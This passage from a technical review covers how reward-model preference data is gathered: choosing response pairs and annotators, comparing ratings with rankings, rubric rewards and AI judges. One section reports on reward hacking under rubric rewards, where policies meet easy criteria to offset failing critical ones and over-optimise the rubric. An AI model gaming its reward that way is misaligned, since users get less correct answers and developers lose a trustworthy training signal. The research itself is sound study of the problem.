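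Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy's loss is at most a constant times this trace divided by n, the number of comparisons. The loss is the shortfall in reward, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, which holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, on average over a range of possible true weights. The two bounds differ only in their constants, so the trace is a sensible quantity to minimise. However, Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p). The proof assumes bounded scores, which keep this factor above zero, so its effect can be included in the constants. Those constants can be large when many choices are lopsided.

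The best policy is unknown before training, so the developer has to compute F with the initial policy instead. Han and colleagues prove that this works almost as well if the initial policy is close enough to the best one. They also compared four designs on synthetic data with a known reward.

| Design | How it picks pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Minimises the trace for the true best policy | Small loss at every sample size |
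| Plug-in | Minimises the trace for the initial policy | Almost the same as the oracle |
| Uniform | Gives every pair the same chance | Improves with more data, but needs more comparisons |
| Policy-weighted | Picks each response as often as the initial policy gives it | Large loss, with little improvement |

The policy-weighted design is closest to the common practice of sampling both responses from the current policy. It did badly because the simulated policy gave the same few responses most of the time, so most comparisons involved those responses. Han and colleagues deliberately made the initial policy this concentrated, and in one of the two simulations they also kept the rewards close together. The difference between designs could be smaller with a more varied policy.

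In another simulation with 12 features and 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, the plug-in design's loss was 4% to 44% lower than that of Dope, an earlier optimal-design method. It was 58% to 61% lower than that of ActiveDPO, which is meant to select pairs over several rounds. Han and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with only one batch, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it performs with several.

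They also tested the plug-in design on the language model GPT-2-large, using IMDb film reviews, a sentiment classifier as the reward, and a budget of 175 labelled comparisons. In one test, they used the design to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, they used it to choose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tests, the trained policy achieved a better trade-off between reward and drift than a policy trained on the first 175 prompts or the first two responses, respectively.

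For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the design selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. At all three sampling temperatures, the model trained on the selected pairs had a higher win rate than one trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the file. A random subset would have been a better baseline, because the start of the file may contain a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from the rest. Each prompt also had only one pair, so the experiment did not test choosing among many responses to the same prompt.

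Tying the design to one policy could be a disadvantage if developers later change the objective weights. In the accuracy and tone example, only 9% of the comparisons are about tone, which may be too few if the developer gives tone more weight. A D-optimal design is less efficient for the original policy but safer for a reward model that will be used with several weightings.

### Choosing the annotator as well

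*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) extends D-optimal selection to the choice of annotator. Each annotator has a consistency β for each subject, since someone might judge legal answers more reliably than music recommendations. The annotator picks the first response with probability p = σ(β × score gap), and the comparison adds β²p(1 − p) x xᵀ to the information matrix. The algorithm then picks the pair and annotator that together increase the determinant most. Developers could use a similar method to choose which objective to ask about.

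The most consistent annotator isn't always the most informative, because near-certain choices give little information about the size of a score gap. For a pair with a score gap of 1, the factor β²p(1 − p) falls from 0.44 when β is 2.4 to 0.02 when β is 8.

In a simulation with five features and 1,000 comparisons, choosing both the pair and the annotator gave the most precise weights. Based on the reported determinants, matching that precision would take about 1.5 times as many comparisons if only the pair were chosen, about 2.4 times as many if the pair were chosen with a criterion that leaves out p(1 − p), and about eight times as many if both pair and annotator were chosen at random.

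The gains were much smaller on real data. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons from PRISM to learn weights on 3,072 features from a frozen language model. They used the learned reward to pick the best of two to four responses to each question. With batches of 50, the chosen responses had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100 when the algorithm selected both pairs and annotators, and 68.7 when both were chosen at random. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. When the algorithm selected only the pairs, the average was 68.4 at both batch sizes, which was worse than random selection. The method also requires an estimate of each annotator's consistency, so the developer needs some labels before selection can begin.

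### When other rules do better

D-optimal selection is designed to estimate all the weights precisely, but some developers only need to predict the winner of every pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that, for this purpose, D-optimal and similar rules waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule instead favours pairs for which the confidence interval for the score gap extends well to both sides of zero.

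In the paper's example, each of d pairs involves a different attribute. All but one of the pairs have a score gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. A rule that estimates every gap equally precisely needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the paper's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 labels against 120, before constants and logarithmic factors. The paper's rule saves labels by estimating the 19 larger gaps only roughly, which makes it less suitable for a reward model with adjustable objective weights.

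*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label, and the two that looked for large predicted quality gaps produced the best datasets overall for training both reward models and policies. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses, an ensemble of small networks estimated each response's quality and uncertainty, and the rule picked two responses for a language model to judge. The other rules included random selection and one that picks the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. The two large-gap rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

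These results don't show that large quality gaps are good for learning trade-offs, because many such pairs will be one-sided, like those in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof. The benchmarks included tests of mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness, but a model could do well on all of them without learning how to weigh accuracy against caution.

Selecting pairs may also work no better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train four models with up to seven billion parameters on fresh responses from the current policy. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest reward gaps implied by the policy. Models trained on these pairs had no better win rates overall than models trained on random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training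 took about 20 times as long.

The selection rule made training more stable for Gemma 2B on harmlessness prompts. With random pairs, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 percentage points with one automated judge and about 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's responses are already so useful for training that random pairs are enough. Another possibility is that all the responses came from one policy and were too similar for selection to help much. They tested only one active rule, which did not use an information matrix, so their results are weak evidence against D-optimal selection. But the results show that a developer should compare any selection rule with random pairs before adopting it.

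### What selection cannot fix

To choose informative pairs, the developer needs estimates of the weights that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Suppose a developer believes that an attribute has a weight of 1 and chooses pairs that differ by 2.4 units. If the true weight is 3, the score gap is 7.2 and almost every annotator picks the same response. These pairs provide only 9% as much information as the best pairs would. If the true weight is 0.5, they still provide 58%. Overestimating a weight is therefore safer than underestimating it by a similar factor. Working in small batches reduces the effect of a wrong estimate, because the developer can correct the estimates after each batch.

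For neural reward models, the developer also has to approximate the reward as a weighted sum near the current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

Careful selection can worsen coverage of attributes missing from the feature vector. If the vector includes accuracy and detail but not caution, two answers that differ only in caution have a feature difference of zero. An optimal design will never choose that pair, although random selection sometimes would. Mixing in some random pairs protects against this and gives the developer a fairer test set.

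Leaving an interaction out of the model can have a similar effect. With two-level attributes and votes close to 50:50, the largest feature differences come from mirror-image pairs, in which the responses have opposite levels on every attribute. A D-optimal design for two main effects uses only these pairs, which provide no information about the interaction, as in Xuan and colleagues' survey of computer monitors. If the developer adds the interaction as a third feature, the best design uses mirror-image pairs for only a third of the comparisons. In the rest, the responses differ on just one attribute.

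A selection rule can only choose from the responses in the pool, but it can help a lot when useful pairs are rare but present. In the earlier example, where differences in accuracy and detail had a correlation of 0.9, estimating the contrast between their weights with a standard error of 0.1 took about 4,000 random comparisons. If the differences are normally distributed and the developer labels only the 10% of pairs where the two differences are furthest apart, about 910 comparisons are enough, though the developer has to generate about 9,100 pairs to find them.

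If accuracy and detail always rise together in the pool of candidate responses, no rule for selecting pairs can separate their weights. Han and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for each prompt and each direction that matters, at least two candidates differ noticeably along that direction. They point out that if the candidates are near-duplicates, some directions cannot be learned however many comparisons the developer collects.

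Real pools may often not meet this condition. The rough estimate from Zhang and colleagues' data is that about 8% of ordinary pairs contrast a traditional response with another kind, so a selection rule could make such pairs up to 12 times as common among the labelled ones. But if no model writes an answer that is, for example, both traditional and self-expressive, the developer has to get one another way, such as by prompting for more varied candidates or asking a person to write it.

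## Collecting more than one overall choice per pair

An overall choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, however well the developer chooses the pair. An annotator who reads two answers about a painkiller also knows which is more accurate and which is more cautious. Developers can collect some of this knowledge by asking annotators to choose the better response on each objective, rate each attribute, rank several responses, or check responses against written criteria.

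### What each format costs

Suppose a developer has m responses to a prompt and K objectives. The table counts the judgements for K = 5 and, in the last row, for ten written criteria.

| Format | Number of judgements | 4 responses | 9 responses | What the labels are about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice on every pair | m(m − 1)/2 | 6 | 36 | The overall score |
| Choice on each objective, every pair | K × m(m − 1)/2 | 30 | 180 | A separate score for each objective |
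| Rating of each attribute | K × m | 20 | 45 | The level of each attribute |
| One overall ranking | 1, of m responses | 1 | 1 | The overall score |
| Check against ten criteria | 10 × m | 40 | 90 | Which of the listed criteria each response meets |

The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of responses, while the number of ratings grows linearly. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for having HelpSteer's annotators rate each response on its own. However, ratings need fewer judgements only when there are more than three responses. Asking about each of K objectives multiplies both numbers by K, so two responses take K choices or 2K ratings. A developer can also skip most of the pairs, since eight of the 36 pairs are enough to link nine responses, though labelling more makes the scores more precise.

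Further judgements about a pair take less time than the first because the annotator has already read the pair. Suppose reading a pair takes two minutes and answering each question about it takes 20 seconds. Five questions about one pair then take 3 minutes 40 seconds, while one question about each of five pairs takes 11 minutes 40 seconds. If the same person answers all the questions, labelling five objectives per pair instead of one produces five times as many labels in about 1.6 times the annotator's time.

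### What separate choices determine

Choices on each objective can identify separate objective scores, as comparisons under stated weights can. They do not determine the objective weights, because annotators are not asked how much accuracy matters relative to caution. The developer still needs some overall choices or has to set the weights by hand. Setting them by hand is difficult because the Bradley–Terry model puts each objective on a scale that depends on how consistently annotators judge it. If 95% of annotators agree on which answer is longer and 70% agree on which is more cautious, the score gaps are 2.9 for length and 0.85 for caution. Equal weights would give length more than three times as much influence as caution on the total for that pair.

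Labeling each objective separately does not correct for poorly chosen pairs. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward model can still learn to give longer answers higher accuracy scores.

### Ratings against choices

Unlike a choice, ratings can show that both responses are bad. But a scale from 0 to 4 is coarse. When Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare responses directly, the annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

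Ratings also depend on who gives them and when. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that people find numbers an unnatural way to express preferences and that their scores shift with mood, while their comparisons are more stable. An annotator's general leniency cancels out when they compare two responses, but not when the responses are rated by different annotators. If leniency varies between annotators with a standard deviation of half a point, it adds an error of about 0.7 points to the difference between the two ratings.

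Training can reduce this problem. HelpSteer's annotators had written definitions of every level and had to pass a test on 35 sample responses. But choices are noisy too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the direction and strength of preference was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering out disputed votes and pairs raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings after filtering. Removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the filtered figures are weak evidence that comparing is more reliable than rating.

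An annotator's opinion of one attribute can also influence the rating of another. Suppose accuracy and caution are unrelated and vary equally, but the annotator adds half of each attribute's value to the other's rating. The two ratings will then have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody could distinguish this from a real correlation using the ratings alone, so some of the strong correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 may have arisen this way. Giving each attribute to a different annotator would help, but it would lose the time saved by having one person answer every question.

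Wang and colleagues also compared ratings and choices as training data, using the same responses and a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks a good response above a bad one, the model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 and the one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. Standard Bradley–Terry training on the choices gave 91.5, and giving more weight to strong preferences raised this to 92.7. Training first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the choices gave the best results, 93.7, or 94.1 with a further adjustment to the model's parameters. The four extra attributes did not improve the overall ranking, but they are meant for changing the objective weights later, which RewardBench does not test.

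### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs, but they could have fitted a model to the whole ranking. The usual choice is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is proportional to e raised to the response's score. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 67%. B then beats C with probability 73%, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 49%.

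Splitting the ranking treats A against B, B against C and A against C as three independent choices. This assigns 13% of the probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting the ranking and fitting it whole both converge on the true weights, but that fitting it whole gives a lower variance in large samples. In their simulations, with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, fitting the whole ranking had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than of four. Their error bound for small samples favours splitting, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

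When all the responses have nearly equal scores, splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision as using each ranking whole. Under the same condition, a ranking of nine responses provides about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, even though it splits into 36 pairs. It still requires less reading, because 12 separate pairs would contain 24 responses.

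Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven options, since people struggle to keep many in mind. Zintgraf and colleagues tested how much effort ranking and pairwise comparison take by asking 50 online participants to find the best of 50 job offers. Each query introduced one new offer, which participants either compared with their current favourite or placed in a growing ranking. They answered about 15 pairwise queries a minute, but only 8 to 10 ranking queries. Both formats led to similarly good offers, and participants most often named ranking as the format they preferred. In simulations, which ignored effort, ranking found better options from the same number of queries. Each offer had only three attributes, so ranking long chatbot answers would probably be much harder.

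Rankings of three or more responses also contain best-of-three choices, which can show which preferences tend to occur together. But an overall ranking does not separate the objectives, and collecting a ranking for each objective would again multiply the number of labels by K.

### Choosing the objective along with the pair

A developer who cannot afford every label could ask about accuracy for some pairs and caution for others. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, propose a method for deciding which question to ask, called OGC-DPO. It trains a policy with DPO and treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate query. One round has six steps:

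1. The current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. For each pair, the program computes q, the probability that the first response wins according to the policy's own implied reward. It also computes φ, the direction in which training on the pair would change the policy, compressed to 4,096 numbers and scaled to length one.
3. For each objective k, a small estimator predicts p_k, the probability that the first response wins on that objective.
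4. Each query gets the score |q − p_k| × √(φᵀ V_k⁻¹ φ). V_k is a coverage matrix for objective k alone. It starts as the identity matrix, and each earlier query about objective k adds (q − p_k)² φφᵀ.
5. The program selects the query with the highest score, updates that objective's matrix, and repeats until it has 300 queries.
6. The annotator labels each selected pair on the selected objective. The researchers update the estimators and train the policy on the new labels.

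In the first round the estimators have no training, so the program picks queries at random, with the same number for each objective.

Suppose the policy's implied reward gives the first of two answers a 70% chance of winning. The estimators predict 70% for accuracy and 20% for caution. The accuracy query scores zero because its prediction matches the policy's 70%. The caution query scores 0.5 if no earlier caution labels cover that direction, and 0.27 after ten similar ones. Those ten labels do not lower the score of any accuracy query, whereas a single coverage matrix for all objectives would count the direction as covered for accuracy too.

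The selection works like the D-optimal rule, but with (q − p_k)² in place of p(1 − p). It therefore favours labels that should change the policy over labels with uncertain outcomes. A query with q and p_k both at 50% scores zero, although its outcome is as uncertain as possible. If an estimator shares the policy's error about a pair, the program detects no disagreement and does not request a label, so the error can persist. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate estimators.

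They tested OGC-DPO on three datasets and three language models with three to nine billion parameters. Each method received 1,800 labels, 300 in each of six rounds. APO and ActiveDPO are earlier methods that choose pairs without choosing objectives. The table gives the average reward for the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the reported standard deviations.

| Dataset | Objectives | Random queries | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
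|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 9.37 | 8.56 ± 0.07 | 8.61 ± 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 79.69 ± 0.27 | 79.63 ± 0.22 | 79.80 ± 0.09 | 80.01 ± 0.07 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 69.46 ± 0.15 | 69.41 ± 0.12 | 69.45 ± 0.10 | 69.55 ± 0.14 |

The rows have different reward scales. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the rewards come from two models whose scores have no fixed range, and individual responses quoted in the paper score from −30 to 21. For the other two datasets, the rewards are ArmoRM's scores multiplied by 100, and the quoted HelpSteer responses score between 35 and 91. The gain of 1.35 over random queries with two objectives therefore cannot be compared directly with the gain of 0.09 with five.

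It makes more sense to compare each gain with the standard deviations in its own row. The gain with two objectives is more than 20 times OGC-DPO's standard deviation, while the gain with five is smaller than either method's standard deviation. These standard deviations cover only three repeats of the evaluation, so they leave out variation from retraining the policy. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which suggests a real advantage, but that advantage is very small with five objectives.

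The way the researchers produced the labels may explain this. They used reward models instead of annotators, and the first response won with probability σ(score gap). The gaps can be huge on PKU-SafeRLHF, where a refusal to give a senator's home address beat an answer by 45 points on harmlessness, making the label practically certain. ArmoRM's scores before multiplication are mostly between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's HelpSteer examples, two answers differ by 0.02 in helpfulness, so the better one wins 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing a preference that weak from chance at two standard errors takes about 40,000 labels. If most gaps were this small, 1,800 labels would have provided little information under any selection rule.

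The HelpSteer average also counts complexity and verbosity as objectives to increase, so a policy can raise it by becoming wordier. For Qwen3.5-9B, the other methods gained mainly on those two objectives and lost helpfulness or correctness, while OGC-DPO improved both helpfulness and correctness. These per-objective results are better evidence for OGC-DPO than the average is.

Giving each method the same number of questions favours OGC-DPO if the annotators are people, because reading each new pair takes time. With five objectives, ActiveDPO and APO each picked 60 pairs per round and asked all five questions about each, while OGC-DPO could spread its questions over as many as 300 pairs. If reading a pair takes two minutes and answering each question takes 20 seconds, OGC-DPO's annotation could take about three times as long. Vu and colleagues accept that counting pairs would be fairer if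 one annotation returned all the labels at once.

### Pairs on which objectives conflict

Some developers remove pairs on which the objectives favour different responses because they think these pairs confuse training. Vu and colleagues tested this by preventing OGC-DPO from selecting such pairs. The average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, most sharply on PKU-SafeRLHF for two of the three models. When OGC-DPO could select conflicting pairs, they made up 50% to 60% of its selections on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer.

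These pairs score higher because the policy has only one implied reward. If the estimators predict 80% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness, q must be at least 30 percentage points away from one of them. When the objectives agree, the policy can match every prediction, and the scores fall to zero if it does.

Not every conflict is useful. Two nearly identical refusals to give the senator's address also counted as conflicting, because one scored 0.25 higher on helpfulness and the other 2.69 higher on harmlessness. Conflicts also become more common as objectives are added. If each objective favoured a response at random, two objectives would conflict on half of all pairs and five would conflict on 94%, so the high share of conflicting pairs on HelpSteer is unsurprising. The drop in reward without conflicting pairs is stronger evidence that these pairs are useful.

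### Checks against written criteria

Since 2025, many developers have replaced the learned reward with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A language model acting as judge checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually with a reference answer. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding common errors 0.9. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten.

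To compare several kinds of reward, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria. All the rubric versions in this table use the single mark.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
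| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, and human-written ones were no better than those a model wrote from good reference answers. In a separate test, one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than lists written for each prompt, because it missed what particular prompts required.

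A rubric avoids much of the coverage problem because the developer sets the weights instead of estimating them from choices. If accuracy and caution each have their own criterion, the developer does not need pairs that separate them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes versions that keep the judge's verdicts as a vector instead of combining them into one number, which would let a developer change the weights later.

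However, any attribute missing from the list has a weight of zero. Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question gives 1 point for the correct answer, 0.7 for advice to see a doctor and 0.3 for listing side effects. A wrong answer that includes the advice and the side effects gets half marks, the same as a correct answer with neither. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that exploit this by meeting easy criteria to make up for failing a critical one. The rubric also has no criterion against padding, so a correct answer with the advice, the side effects and several false statements gets full marks. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes dividing each response into units and measuring *precision*, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score. With equal weights, a response with full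 marks and a precision of 40% would score 0.57.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two problems with rubric rewards. The judge can credit criteria that a response does not meet, and the rubric can omit things that matter. They trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges' most common mistake was to credit a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of its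 parts.

Using a stronger judge in training did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Frontier models given the rubric rated the trained policy's responses above the original model's, but those without it rated them below. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less correct, concise and relevant. The policy had over-optimised the rubric, as a policy can over-optimise a learned reward model.

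These findings also weaken the earlier results of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. Some of their gain on HealthBench may come from policies that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their relative gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is much less open to this objection.

Several methods from 2026 try to close the gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, and mentions another method that drops a random subset of the criteria at every step so the list keeps changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. This weakens the objection that a rubric covers only what its writers foresaw, though a person or a system still has to notice each new error.

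The cost depends mostly on the judge. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so ten criteria would take 160 verdicts per prompt at each step. Even so, *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost about $12 over 50 training steps in a small run with 402 prompts and about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. Style and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reads verdicts from a model's internal features. A policy trained with it reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained with an ordinary eight-billion-parameter judge, which took 10.7 times as long.

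Developers can also check fewer criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats the verdicts on criteria like exam answers, as evidence about one underlying quality, and selects the criteria that are most informative about it. This assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher quality, so it suits a rubric of medical facts better than one in which caution and directness conflict.

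### Can AI judges supply the missing labels?

If a language model can check criteria for a few dollars, it could also choose between responses on every objective. The HelpSteer team rejected this in 2023 because nobody had established the biases and limits of GPT-4's labels. Later evidence is more favorable for narrow questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three panel models' agreement with human graders on medical and scientific criteria was within the range of agreement between people. But the graders decided whether a response met a stated criterion, which is different from predicting how people would weigh one objective against another.

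The most direct test of that harder task comes from Hung, Midha and colleagues (September 2026). In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, they repeated 13 experiments from six published conjoint studies on political topics such as immigration and housing. They used five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to simulate the respondents. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same profiles where the records allowed it.

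| What the simulation had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each attribute level | Close match in every experiment, with every model |
| Direction of each attribute's effect | Usually right |
| Size of each effect | Often wrong by more than 5 percentage points |
| Which combinations of levels people chose | Significant difference in 73% of 165 runs |
| Each person's own choices | Below the researchers' threshold in every run they could test |

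An error of 5 percentage points is large because the median effect in highly cited conjoint studies is about that size. Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects. The results often differed between models by more than the sampling error, but changing the temperature made little difference.

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Hung and colleagues avoided models that reason at length, so current models may do better. But the published results were probably in the models' training data, which should have made the match look closer than it would for a new question. Political choices also differ from choices between chatbot answers.

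The pattern of errors matters for reward models because the effect sizes are the objective weights. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 2 and caution a weight of 1, and an AI judge's choices imply weights of 1 and 1.5. The judge's weights both have the right sign, but when one answer is a point more accurate and the other a point more cautious, 73% of people pick the accurate one, while the judge picks it 38% of the time. Collecting more AI labels would make the estimates of the judge's weights more precise but would not bring them closer to people's weights.

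A developer could instead use AI judges to score responses on each objective and have people make the overall choices. If the scores on five objectives are reliable, the developer only has to estimate five weights. By the best-case formula 4d/ε², about 500 human comparisons would determine the score gaps to within 0.2. They would also determine the weights if the pairs vary enough in all five directions.

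## Reward models that need fewer comparisons

Developers can reduce the number of human comparisons a reward model needs by replacing some of the data with assumptions. They can have AI judges score each objective, train on ratings and comparisons together, or build every user's reward from a few shared directions.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Overall choices are plentiful, but careful ratings of separate attributes are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, designed a reward model called SMORM in which each kind of data makes up for gaps in the other. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a feature vector f. Two linear layers, or heads, then use the same features. One gives an overall score, w_Sᵀf, and the other gives K attribute scores, w_Mᵀf. Training minimises the sum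 of two losses:

−log σ(w_Sᵀf(chosen) − w_Sᵀf(rejected)) + ‖w_Mᵀf(rated) − ratings‖²

The first term is averaged over the comparisons and the second over the rated responses, which can come from a different dataset. Both terms adjust the features. If the network learns from the ratings to tell correctness from length, the overall head can use that distinction even when the network could not have learned it from the comparisons alone. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes another model that learns from both kinds of data and skips any attribute that a dataset leaves unrated.

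SMORM's main theorem concerns what a high overall score implies about the attributes. Once both heads fit their data as well as possible, every response satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

In the proof, each attribute's score is β_k times the overall score, plus a remainder. The constant c is the average of the β_k, and ε limits the remainder. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.8 for each point of overall score and caution falls by 0.2. Then c is 0.3, and a five-point rise in the overall score raises the guaranteed average by 1.5. The guarantee covers only the average, so a single objective can still get worse. In this example, if the remainders stay the same, accuracy rises by 4 and caution falls by 1.

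Even the guarantee for the average assumes that the covariances between the overall score and the attribute ratings do not add up to a negative number. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption positive correlation, and they justify it by arguing that better responses tend to get higher ratings overall. If annotators' overall score were the sum of the rated attributes, the covariances would add up to the variance of that sum, which cannot be negative however much the attributes conflict. The total can be negative when annotators weight attributes unequally. Suppose annotators choose only on accuracy, caution ratings have twice the standard deviation of accuracy ratings, and the two have a correlation of −0.6. If accuracy has a variance of 1, the covariances are 1 and −1.2, which add up to −0.2, so the assumption fails. When the total is exactly zero, c is zero and a high overall score guarantees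 nothing extra.

Poor directional coverage also weakens the guarantee, because ε includes a factor of one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ for the comparisons. If that eigenvalue falls a hundredfold and nothing else changes, ε rises tenfold. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that this leaves the direction of the weights unchanged. That is true for normally distributed feature differences but not in general.

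The inequality would also hold for two heads fitted separately to a frozen network, so it does not show that joint training helps. A second theorem addresses this by showing that ratings and comparisons each add information about the shared parameters, so using both reduces the variance of the estimates. The theorem assumes that one setting of the network can fit both kinds of data. If the objectives compete for the network's capacity, joint training can introduce a bias that the theorem does not account for.

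### Conflict inside a shared network

Some objectives conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that in dialogue tasks, the reward models for paired objectives systematically disagreed about which response was better. On summarisation, they agreed about half the time, as expected if their scores were unrelated.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both. They counted the test items that at least one single-objective model got right. The models trained on both got only 57% of these right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

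Those percentages make mixing look worse than it was. When the helpful and harmless models prefer opposite responses, one of them must be right, and no single model could be right every time. Across the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the helpful-only models. The networks' internals provide better evidence of interference. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness or harmlessness were common to both, and copying their activations from the helpful and harmless models pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. The experiment did not include SMORM, whose separate heads remove competition for a single output but not for shared features.

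*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), on image generation, handles conflicts between dimensions by giving the model a label for which image won on each one. From a single pair, the model can then learn that one image looks better and that the other matches the prompt better. The method needs a label for each dimension, so it saves less data.

### How much data SMORM saves

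Zhang and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. SMORM also learned from HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last two columns are out-of-distribution tests, with pairs from sources that were not in the training data. GRM is a competing method that also trains the reward model to generate text.

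| Comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | SMORM, overall head | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Bradley–Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | SMORM, overall head | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, SMORM beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 comparisons in all three tests, so the ratings in effect replaced 360,000 comparisons. SMORM did not beat every alternative, since an ensemble of three ordinary models trained on 400,000 comparisons scored 73.7 on MT-Bench.

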